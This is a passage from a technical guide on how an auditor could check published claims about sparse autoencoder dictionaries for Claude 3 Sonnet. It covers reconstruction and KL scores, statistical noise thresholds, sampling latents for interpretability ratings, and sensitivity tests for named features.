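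The increase in loss can also miss damage, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Take two tokens where the clean model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 each time, and the spliced model gives 0.8 and 0.3125. The average loss is the same in both cases, because 0.8 × 0.3125 equals 0.5 × 0.5. The predictions have changed a good deal, however. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the spliced model's probabilities *q* have moved from the clean model's probabilities *p* across the whole vocabulary:

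$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If there are only two possible tokens, the KL divergence in this example averages 0.15, while the loss increase is zero. KL is especially useful for Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic had fine-tuned it for conversation. The model is no longer optimized purely to predict web text, so a distortion that makes it behave more like an ordinary text predictor could lower its loss. The auditor should compute KL batch by batch, running the clean and spliced models side by side, because storing a probability for every possible token at ten million positions would take terabytes.

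*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) expresses the loss increase in terms of the training compute a language model would need to reach the spliced loss. OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the residual stream to zero. The researchers considered this score too generous, because zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor dictionary scores well. When they measured by compute instead, the spliced loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

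The conversion needs a scaling law, which is a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute. Its result is sensitive to the shape of that curve:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is compute and *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. In the example above, with an exponent α of 0.05 and *E* at zero, a spliced loss of 2.20 corresponds to about 15% of the original compute. With *E* at 1.5, it corresponds to about 0.1%. Both curves pass through the clean loss of 2.00, so an auditor would need the losses of smaller models from the same family on the same text to tell which curve was right. A developer would consider those figures highly confidential. The curve also describes models before fine-tuning, which makes it harder to apply to a fine-tuned model.

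The measure does not seem to have become common. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the change in language-model loss, and Delisle and Tan report the raw increase in loss. The 2024 comparison is still a good reason to distrust any percentage of loss recovered that is reported without a raw figure.

### Choices that move the numbers

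Explained variance and loss can disagree, so neither can stand in for the other. He and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, found that allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to predictions. Delisle and Tan measured both scores on several open models with dictionaries of one design:

| Model | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the largest direction | Loss increase |
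|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 79.2% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

The dictionary with the highest explained variance increases downstream loss the most, and the one with the lowest increases it the least. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but the column for variance outside the largest direction suggests a cause.

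**First-token outliers.** Many models produce massive activations, a few enormous values that often occur at the first token. These can make most of the variance lie along a single direction, which a dictionary can rebuild almost perfectly without capturing much else. In that case, if the direction holds a share *w* of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the overall unexplained share. In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 99.888%, so when 0.037% of the overall variance is unexplained, about 33% of the variance outside that direction is unexplained.

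Leaving out the first token sometimes solves this. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the largest direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7% because large activations also occur at other positions. The auditor should therefore compute explained variance three ways: on all tokens, without the first token of each document, and with the largest direction removed. A big gap between the results would indicate a problem. This problem could matter for Claude 3 Sonnet even at the published bound of 65%. If one direction held 60% of the variance and the dictionary reconstructed it perfectly, an overall figure of 65% would mean that the dictionary explained only 12.5% of the remaining variance.

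*Context length* changes how much these outliers affect the scores. Gao and colleagues cut text into pieces of 64 tokens, while He and colleagues evaluated on pieces of 1,024, so first tokens count sixteen times as heavily in the shorter pieces. Short pieces also give the model less context, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. An auditor who uses the wrong length will usually get a different clean loss from the developer's, even before inserting a dictionary. Plotting each score against token position helps separate the two effects, because outliers produce a spike at the start and missing context produces a gradual slope.

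A missing normalisation constant causes errors in latent strengths, but normalisation can also change the score. Multiplying every activation by one constant, as Templeton and colleagues do, leaves explained variance unchanged because the constant cancels. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own numbers and scale the result to length one, so an outlier counts no more than any other token. Delisle and Tan scored one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries on both normalised and original activations. The unexplained share outside the largest direction was 1.03 times the overall figure on the normalised activations and 10.9 times on the original ones.

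Filtering has a similar effect. Qwen Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Qwen models, was trained without activations of extreme length, but the cutoff was not published. Delisle and Tan tried three cutoffs, each of which removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested. Without those activations, the ratio between the two error shares fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. An auditor without the developer's filter could easily conclude that the dictionary, the formula or the files were wrong.

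Other mistakes leave clearer traces:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Measuring the spread of activations from zero instead of from their mean | A fake dictionary that always outputs the mean activation scores above 0%, when it should score exactly 0% |
| Dividing lengths instead of squared lengths | The unexplained share is the square root of what it should be, so 9% appears as 30% |
| Not reversing the normalisation before splicing | Explained variance is right but the spliced loss is terrible |
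| Counting padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch equally long | L0 and explained variance change when the auditor changes the batch size |
| Scoring on chat instead of web text | Scores are worse on chat but match the developer's on web text |
| Using a dictionary from an earlier snapshot of the model | Scores are somewhat worse on every kind of text and recover when the auditor loads the earlier snapshot |

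The second mistake can arise from an honest difference in definitions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, without squaring either length or subtracting a mean. This is a valid measure of error, but subtracting it from one does not give explained variance.

A poor score on chat would not contradict the 65% figure, which covers only text like the dictionary's training text. The same limit applies to the results of He and colleagues, who trained and scored dictionaries for instruction-tuned models on educational web pages. But the chat score is more relevant to anyone who wants to monitor a chatbot with a dictionary, so the auditor should report it separately.

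The auditor needs to check which snapshot of the model the dictionary was fitted to, because a company may go on training a model after its researchers have started work on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues state that they studied version 3.0, released on 4 March 2024. If there are two candidate snapshots, the auditor can measure the dictionary's reconstruction error on both. The error should be lower on the snapshot the dictionary was fitted to, provided that the snapshots differ by more than the rounding noise.

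### Deciding whether two numbers agree

Suppose the auditor gets 0.671 and the developer 0.675. Whether that is a disagreement depends on how much the score varies when nothing relevant has changed. Chanin measured this variation for SAEBench, which Chanin calls the de facto standard suite for comparing sparse autoencoders. Chanin scored one dictionary five times with different random seeds. The dictionary had about 65,000 latents and was trained on the open model Gemma-2-2b. Since it was the same each time, any spread had to come from the scoring.

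The suite includes several tests. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a property of a text, such as its language, from only a few latents, and sae-probes does this on 113 datasets instead of five. Autointerp is SAEBench's automated interpretability score. RAVEL tests whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing latents reduces a classifier's accuracy for one category without affecting the others.

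| Score | Average of five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, "cause" | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
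| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

The last column applies to two single runs. If *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs, two scores differ reliably at the 95% level when the gap between them exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\times s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 appears because both scores are noisy. The factor *t*, which is 2.78 here, accounts for five runs giving only a rough estimate of the noise. For sae-probes with five latents, *s* is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008, so scores of 0.800 and 0.805 are compatible, but 0.800 and 0.810 are not. Chanin repeated the five runs on three other dictionaries. Across all four, the standard deviation for SCR with 500 latents ranged from 0.007 to 0.060, so an auditor would do best to repeat the five runs on the dictionary being audited.

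Averaging several runs lets an auditor detect smaller differences. Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3*s* with three runs on each side and about 1.5*s* with five. The paper's printed values, 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, do not follow from the formula and would make an auditor report too many disagreements. Even with the correct thresholds, an auditor who checks many scores will find some false disagreements. With eleven independent scores and no real differences, the chance that at least one difference exceeds its 95% threshold is 43%.

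An auditor has little reason to use SCR or TPP, because both fail as measures of dictionary quality, regardless of their noise. Chanin followed four dictionaries through training and found that both scores, computed with 500 latents, got worse while reconstruction error and most other scores improved. Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on synthetic activations, where the true directions are known. At the standard setting of ten latents, a perfect dictionary got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP at ten latents had almost no correlation with how well a dictionary had recovered the true directions, and SCR at 500 latents had a negative correlation of −0.64. These results depend on how the synthetic data are built, since SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model. The decline during training does not share that weakness because it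 occurred on a real language model.

Chanin's comparison of new runs with SAEBench's published results shows how to use a threshold. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the average autointerp score over five runs was 0.820, and the published score was 0.828. Because this compares an average of five runs with a single result, the multiplier for the standard deviation is 2.78 × √1.2, or 3.04. The standard deviation was about 0.003, so the limit is about 0.009, and the gap of 0.008 falls narrowly within it. For SCR with 500 latents, the scores were 0.302 and 0.344. That gap of 0.042 is about five times as large, but the scores still agree because the limit is 0.112.

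The SCR result shows a weakness of such tests, which is that very different scores can count as a match when the score is noisy. TPP with 50 latents had an average of 0.094 and a threshold of 0.083, so a dictionary scoring 0.02 would match. Before treating agreement as confirmation, the auditor should check that the threshold is smaller than a difference that would matter. For the 65% claim, that difference is one percentage point, as given in the earlier table of claims.

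Explained variance, KL and loss were the scores that best distinguished the dictionaries in Chanin's training runs, but the audit doesn't report the smallest reliable difference for them. An auditor can estimate it by scoring five separate samples of text. Suppose the explained variances are 0.671, 0.668, 0.674, 0.669 and 0.673. Their average is 0.671 and their standard deviation is 0.0025, so a single figure from the developer agrees if it is within 3.04 × 0.0025, or about 0.008, of the average. A figure of 0.675 would agree but 0.690 would not, even though 0.690 and the auditor's average both satisfy the published claim of at least 65%.

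To trace a disagreement like that, the auditor first scores the dictionary on the developer's own evaluation text. This removes sampling noise, so the results should match to within the rounding tolerance. If they don't, the two sides are using different code, settings or files. If the results match on the developer's text and differ only on new text, the difference comes from the text. The new text may be of a different kind, or the developer may have scored the dictionary on its own training data.

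An auditor could closely match every reconstruction score and still not know whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one latent at a time and have no structure. Partly random dictionaries can also do well on several SAEBench scores, some of which don't depend on the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained dictionary, its sparse-probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, though splicing the reconstruction into the model would have exposed the damage.

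## Sampling latents at random to judge interpretability

To estimate what share of latents have a meaning that a person could state, an auditor has to draw latents at random and count how many are interpretable. Published examples can't establish this share. The 34M dictionary has about 11.7 million live latents, so even if only 1% of them were interpretable, the researchers would have had about 117,000 good examples to choose from.

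### The published examples and the random comparison

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this criticism on the day the paper appeared in May 2024. He praised the experiments but wrote that the work, like much prominent interpretability research before it, consisted of illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept". In his view, general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" oversold the work. He also objected that Anthropic had not shown that dictionaries beat other methods at a practical task, but sampling latents can't test that.

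Templeton and colleagues say they include their four showcase features only to demonstrate that interpretable features exist. Separately, they compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict activations on held-out text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. The researchers also inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

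So Casper's criticism fits the showcase better than the whole paper. But the random comparison doesn't establish that most latents are interpretable, because latents could be more interpretable than neurons on average even if most of both were uninterpretable. Templeton and colleagues defer strong claims, "such as most features being interpretable", to a later section, which compares latents with neurons but doesn't give the percentage of latents that are interpretable. The auditor would be repeating the comparison and measuring that percentage for the first time.

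Selecting latents can raise their average interpretability rating, even when they aren't picked for looking clear. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had crowdworkers rate the interpretability of latents from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8, while the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a grammar task averaged 62.3 and the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task about biographies averaged 81.5. Picking latents because they look clear would presumably raise ratings further.

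### Which latents to count

"Most latents" can refer to all latents, to live ones, or to latents weighted by how often they fire. Suppose raters find 82% of live latents interpretable. If dead latents count as failures, the figure for all latents is about 80% in the 1M dictionary (2% dead) but only 29% in the 34M dictionary (65% dead). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) leaves dead latents out of the denominator. This is reasonable for describing the live part of a dictionary, but a reader who sees "82% of 34 million latents" will imagine 27.5 million interpretable latents when there are 9.6 million.

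Which latents count as live also depends on the text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of the latents in a public dictionary of about 131,000 never fired on 10 million tokens of web text. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. The auditor should therefore identify live latents using the same text and sample size used to recompute the share of dead ones.

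Weighting latents by how often they fire can change the result even more. The invented dictionary below has a million live latents, of which an average of 208 are active on each token, within Anthropic's bound of 300.

| Band | Each latent fires on | Live latents | Firings per token | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 token in 100,000 | 900,000 | 9 | 84% |
| Middle | 1 token in 1,000 | 99,000 | 99 | 65% |
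| Frequent | 1 token in 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 20% |

When every latent counts equally, 82% are interpretable, but weighting latents by how often they fire lowers the figure to 44%, because the frequent latents account for 48% of firings despite making up 0.1% of the dictionary. The 82% describes what someone would find by browsing the dictionary, but a person monitoring the model would take a sentence and ask what each active latent means, so the 44% is closer to what they would find.

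Real dictionaries can be at least this uneven. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) surveyed many of them and found that typically only 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fire more than 90% of the time, but in one case 10.18% did. Some evidence also suggests that frequent latents are harder to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, describes a high-frequency band in which almost no latent was crisply interpretable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that very frequent latents in language models reflect real structure, but reports that those aligned with the directions of greatest variance generally have no immediately obvious meaning. An auditor who called such latents uninterpretable because raters couldn't explain them might therefore overlook real structure in the model.

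A simple random sample would largely miss the frequent latents. In the invented dictionary, 300 random draws have a 74% chance of including none of them. The auditor can instead sort the live latents into bands, using the firing counts from the reconstruction run, and draw the same number from each band with the random seed fixed earlier. The overall estimate is

$$\hat p=\sum_h w_h\,\hat p_h$$

where *p̂*ₕ is the interpretable share found in band *h*, and *w*ₕ is either that band's share of live latents or its share of firings. With 100 latents from each of the three bands, the first estimate has a margin of about 6.5 percentage points and the second about 5.8. Three hundred draws without bands would narrow the first margin to 4.3 points but give almost no information about the second. Firing rates also vary within a band, so for the second estimate the auditor should weight each sampled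 latent by its own rate.

### How many latents to rate

If raters find *p̂* of *n* latents interpretable, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, it behaves well with small samples and with shares near 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96.

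| Live latents rated | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 29 | 67% to 92% |
| 100 | 82 | 73% to 88% |
| 300 | 246 | 77% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 820 | 79% to 84% |

The size of the dictionary doesn't appear in the formula, so a random sample of 100 live latents gives as precise an estimate for a dictionary of 34 million as for one of a million. But if 65% of the dictionary is dead, 100 random draws will yield only about 35 live latents, and chance could make that anywhere from about 26 to 44. The auditor should expect to draw about 286 to get 100 live ones. It is simpler to remove the dead latents from the list before drawing.

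A hundred latents are enough to test a claim about "most" unless the result is close. The whole confidence interval lies above 50% if raters find 60 or more interpretable, and below 50% if they find 40 or fewer, in which case the claim fails. Comparing two groups takes many more. If 80% of latents and 70% of neurons were interpretable, the auditor would need about 290 of each to detect the difference 80% of the time, and with 100 of each would detect it only about 37% of the time. The large gap that Templeton and colleagues reported could show up clearly with 100 of each, but failing to find a gap with that sample size would be weak evidence that there is none.

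Some latents will fire too rarely to rate. In 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens gives about 100 passages, which is plenty, but one that fires once per five million gives about two. Running more text through the model doesn't take much compute, since the auditor only has to compute the few hundred sampled latents, not the whole dictionary. If a latent still has too few passages, the auditor should report it as unrated rather than replace it with another draw, which would change the population the sample represents.

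### What the raters see

Each rater gets a set of passages with the firing tokens highlighted and judges whether one meaning covers them. The passages have to come from the whole range of activation strengths, because the strongest ones make almost any latent look as if it has a single clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the strongest passages were more specific but missed more of the weaker firings.

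An auditor can cover a latent's activation range by deciles or by equal steps, and the two give different results. Deciles divide the latent's firings into ten groups of equal size, while equal steps divide the distance from zero to the maximum into ten equal intervals. If 90% of the firings are below a tenth of the maximum, nine of the ten deciles contain only weak firings, while the top nine steps contain the rare strong ones. Sampling by decile therefore shows what a typical firing looks like, and sampling by equal steps puts more weight on the strong firings that probably matter most to the model's output. The auditor can use either method but has to name it in the plan.

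*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has a rating design worth copying. Five people rated 150 random latents from one model, and seven rated 192 from another. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which dictionary or layer each came from, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Some information still leaked, because a debugging problem forced the team to rate one group of dictionaries separately. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used the same three answers with five raters and showed them examples from the full activation range. The auditor should decide beforehand how to count "Maybe". With 70 "Yes", 12 "Maybe" and 18 "No", the share rated interpretable could be 70% or 82%.

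The raters also need items that aren't latents, mixed in without any label:

- *Neurons* are there to repeat the comparison in the 2024 paper.
- *Random directions* show how much meaning raters find in an arbitrary combination of neurons.
- *Shuffled sets* contain passages from many different latents, presented as if they belonged to one. They have no common meaning, so any "Yes" is a false alarm.

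Neurons and random directions need a threshold that makes them fire about as often as the latents. Otherwise a rater could recognise them by the amount of highlighting, and the latents would have an unfair advantage. An SAE latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned level, which removes a lot of weak noise. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* tests whether this noise removal alone explained the latents' better scores. It didn't seem to, since latents without the learned level still scored significantly better than neurons or random directions.

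The shuffled sets allow a rough correction. If raters see a meaning in a fraction φ of them and never miss a real one, the true share of interpretable latents is

$$\frac{\hat p-\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

If raters say "Yes" to 10 of 50 shuffled sets, φ is 20%, and correcting for it lowers an observed 82% to about 78%. Raters also miss real meanings. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* warns that its two raters, who were also its authors, may have been overconfident about some latents and may have missed abstract meanings in others. A few sets with a known meaning, such as passages found by searching for a word, would help the auditor estimate how often raters miss a meaning, though only for simple meanings.

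At least two people should rate every set, but the raw agreement between them can mislead. If each says "Yes" to 82% of sets at random, they will agree about 70% of the time by chance. Agreement of 85% would then be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The workload is manageable. Two raters would need about 67 hours in total if both judge all 300 latents, 100 neurons, 50 random directions and 50 shuffled sets, at four minutes a set.

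### Scoring with a language model

Developers usually leave this work to a language model. One model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A second model, or the same one in a new session, sees only the description and has to predict where the latent fires in other passages. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, gave the describing model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. They then compared several ways of scoring the descriptions, including these:

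| Test | Task for the scoring model | Cost per 1,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | $55 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are ones where it fires | $62 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predict how strongly it fires on every token | $315 to $2,191 | 0.60 |

The costs are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2024 prices and hardly matter for a sample of a few hundred latents. With the cheaper Llama 3.1 70B, detection for all 11.7 million live latents of the 34M dictionary would have cost about $69,000. For the human ratings, people judged how well 81 descriptions fitted passages on a four-point scale. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 are high enough to compare averages over many latents but still allow a lot of disagreement about any single latent.

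Simulation is closest to what Templeton and colleagues did with their 100 latents and 100 neurons, so the auditor has to run it to repeat their result. The score is the correlation between the activations a model predicts from a description and the actual activations. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. EleutherAI's blog gives the example of a model that predicts a firing on every "stop", whatever the context, and still gets a high correlation.

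Detection penalises broad descriptions by including passages where the latent doesn't fire, but the penalty is far too small. Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 passages where it fired and 100 where it didn't. They estimate that a latent fires in fewer than one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text. A description that is right about 95% of each group would score 95% on the test, but on ordinary text it would produce more than 500 false alarms for every correct prediction that the latent fires.

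A scoring model can also do well without using the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing runs for 500 random latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing dictionaries. The site had trimmed most of the activating passages so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted got 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages). The language models that read the descriptions got 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the highlights from the site's code, but a rule that only counted highlighted tokens, which depends less on the reconstruction, still got 96.9%.

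The models may well have used the descriptions, because they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it was wrong. But a score of 83.8% doesn't establish this, because a rule that ignores the description scores higher. An auditor can check by cutting passages at random places and giving the scoring model some descriptions of other latents. When Chen did this in a simulation test, the correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones, which is good evidence that the model was using the descriptions.

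Automated scores are more reliable for a whole sample than for particular latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that average scores stayed fairly stable when they changed the text or drew new examples, but the list of the ten or twenty best latents often changed almost completely. A high average isn't sufficient on its own, because dictionaries trained on models with random weights can get similar averages (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

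The auditor should have people and the scoring model do the same task on part of the sample, then compare both their individual answers and their scores for each latent. Individual answers can match at a high rate even when people and the model disagree about the latents that are hard to judge. *C²R* (2026) reports a test in which three people and GPT-5-mini predicted activations for 30 latents. Their individual answers matched 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74.

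### Scoring without descriptions

A latent can get a low automated score because it has no clear meaning or because the model described it badly, so a developer can always blame the description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this argument with a test called intruder detection. The rater sees five passages, four of which activate the latent at similar strength, and has to find the one that doesn't activate it. The test requires no description, so latents that people can recognise but not easily describe can also score well.

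Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small open model, the researchers, acting as raters, found it 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. With only 56 latents, the true share below 30% could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. The researchers' scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much closer than in the earlier tests with descriptions, and they generally found the latents slightly clearer than Claude did.

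This suits an audit because a model can rate thousands of latents while people check a subset on the identical task. The auditor needs enough trials for each latent. Someone who guesses will get at least half the trials right about 3% of the time with ten trials, and about 0.3% of the time with twenty. The plan also has to include the cut-off for counting a latent as interpretable. In the protein study, 61 of the 141 latents beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, but the study used a stricter cut-off of 50% accuracy.

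Intruder detection can give a high score to a latent with a trivial pattern, because it measures only whether the pattern is recognisable. A latent that fires on every "the" would score close to 100%, since anyone could spot the passage with other words highlighted.

### Whether latents still beat neurons

The tools for describing neurons have improved greatly since the 2024 comparison. Cammarata recalls that in 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says the figures depend on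 how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire asked AI agents that could run experiments to describe neurons. Besides the easy contrast with random text described earlier, they ran two tests that a vague description would be unlikely to pass. In the first, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In the second, they used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

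Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in an open Llama model promotes the word "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. A rater who saw only the passages would probably think they were unrelated. Latents can have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model write words about reputation but fires on no simple pattern of text.

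The neuron results call for some caution. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where they say neurons have most of their influence. Raters who saw the whole range would probably rate neurons lower. The sparsity figures also come from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 models and reports that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries use fewer than 300 latents, but only for a single point in the model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

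Latents have scored higher than neurons in studies that scored both by the same method. Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored significantly lower even when they kept only the most active neurons on each token, and the crowdworkers for *Sparse Feature Circuits* also rated neurons lower. But those studies date from 2024 and used the simpler descriptions of the time. Goodfire's headline figures come from much better descriptions and cover neurons alone. The lead that Templeton and colleagues reported for latents may therefore come from the latents themselves, or it may partly reflect how poorly researchers could describe neurons in 2024.

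An auditor inside Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by describing random latents and random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, once with the 2024 procedure and once with agents that run experiments. The latents and neurons would need the same judge, the same range of activation strengths and similar firing rates. The auditor would treat a neuron's two poles as separate items, since an SAE latent has only one. If latents score higher under both procedures, the published comparison stands. If they score higher only under the 2024 procedure, the auditor will have reproduced Anthropic's measurement and shown that it no longer supports preferring latents to neurons. The second outcome seems a real possibility, but Sonnet is older than the models Goodfire studied, and Cammarata attributes part of the improvement to the models themselves.

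## Testing claimed features on inputs the developer did not choose

A random sample of latents can show how many have a clear meaning, but most safety claims are about particular latents that the developer has named. To test one of these latents, the auditor measures its specificity (how often the concept is present when the latent fires) and its sensitivity (how often the latent fires when the concept is present). The auditor cannot measure sensitivity using only text that the developer collected because the latent fires on it.

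### What Anthropic measured

Templeton and colleagues based their specificity claims on the Claude 3 Opus ratings described earlier. The judge used this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The label fits the passage only vaguely, or fits a part far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | The label fits the highlighted text loosely, or fits the text near it |
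| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Strong activations scored well for all four features, and scores fell as activations weakened. For example, the transit infrastructure feature fires weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or that the labels may be slightly wrong. They were not very worried, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

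The paper plots specificity scores by activation level but gives no overall figure, which could be much lower than a reader would expect from the plots. If 90% of a latent's firings are weak and only 40% of those score 3, its overall specificity is 46%, even if every strong firing scores 3. An auditor should report specificity for all firings as well as for strong ones.

The researchers mostly did not measure sensitivity. They found it hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and they suspected that many latents represent something narrower than their labels suggest. They did one basic check, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In all six examples shown, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, and most references to the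 bridge are less plain than the opening of an encyclopedia article.

Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson published a proper sensitivity test on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant each showcase label was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. They then checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three latents did not fire on most of the relevant snippets, even ones that were clearly about the concept. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about how scars stop nerve fibres from growing, and the tourist attractions latent did not fire on one about Angkor Wat.

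This test provides the most direct evidence about Claude 3 Sonnet, and it comes from the developer. The result counts against using these latents as detectors, though it doesn't contradict the 2024 paper, which claimed only specificity. The team concluded that a latent's activations may be "subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept". An auditor could rerun this test first, since the method and the rating prompt are public.

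### Building the four sets

The auditor fixes the latent's description and the firing threshold before anyone writes a test passage. The developer should confirm the description in writing, including borderline cases such as a passage that calls the Golden Gate Bridge only "the bridge". Two useful thresholds are anything above zero and half the latent's recorded maximum. A latent fires on a passage if its activation passes the threshold on any token other than the marker that opens every text. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found latents in an open Llama model that fire far more strongly on this marker than on any ordinary word. Such a latent would appear to fire on every passage if the marker were counted.

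The auditor then needs four sets of inputs, shown here for the Golden Gate Bridge:

- **Clear positives** mention the bridge by name, in news, fiction, travel advice and other kinds of text.
- **Paraphrases and translations** refer to it without its English name, for instance as the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay.
- **Near misses** share words or a setting with the concept. Examples are Golden Gate Park, the Bay Bridge and a golden gate in a fairy tale.
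- **Ordinary text** is a large random sample from a corpus.

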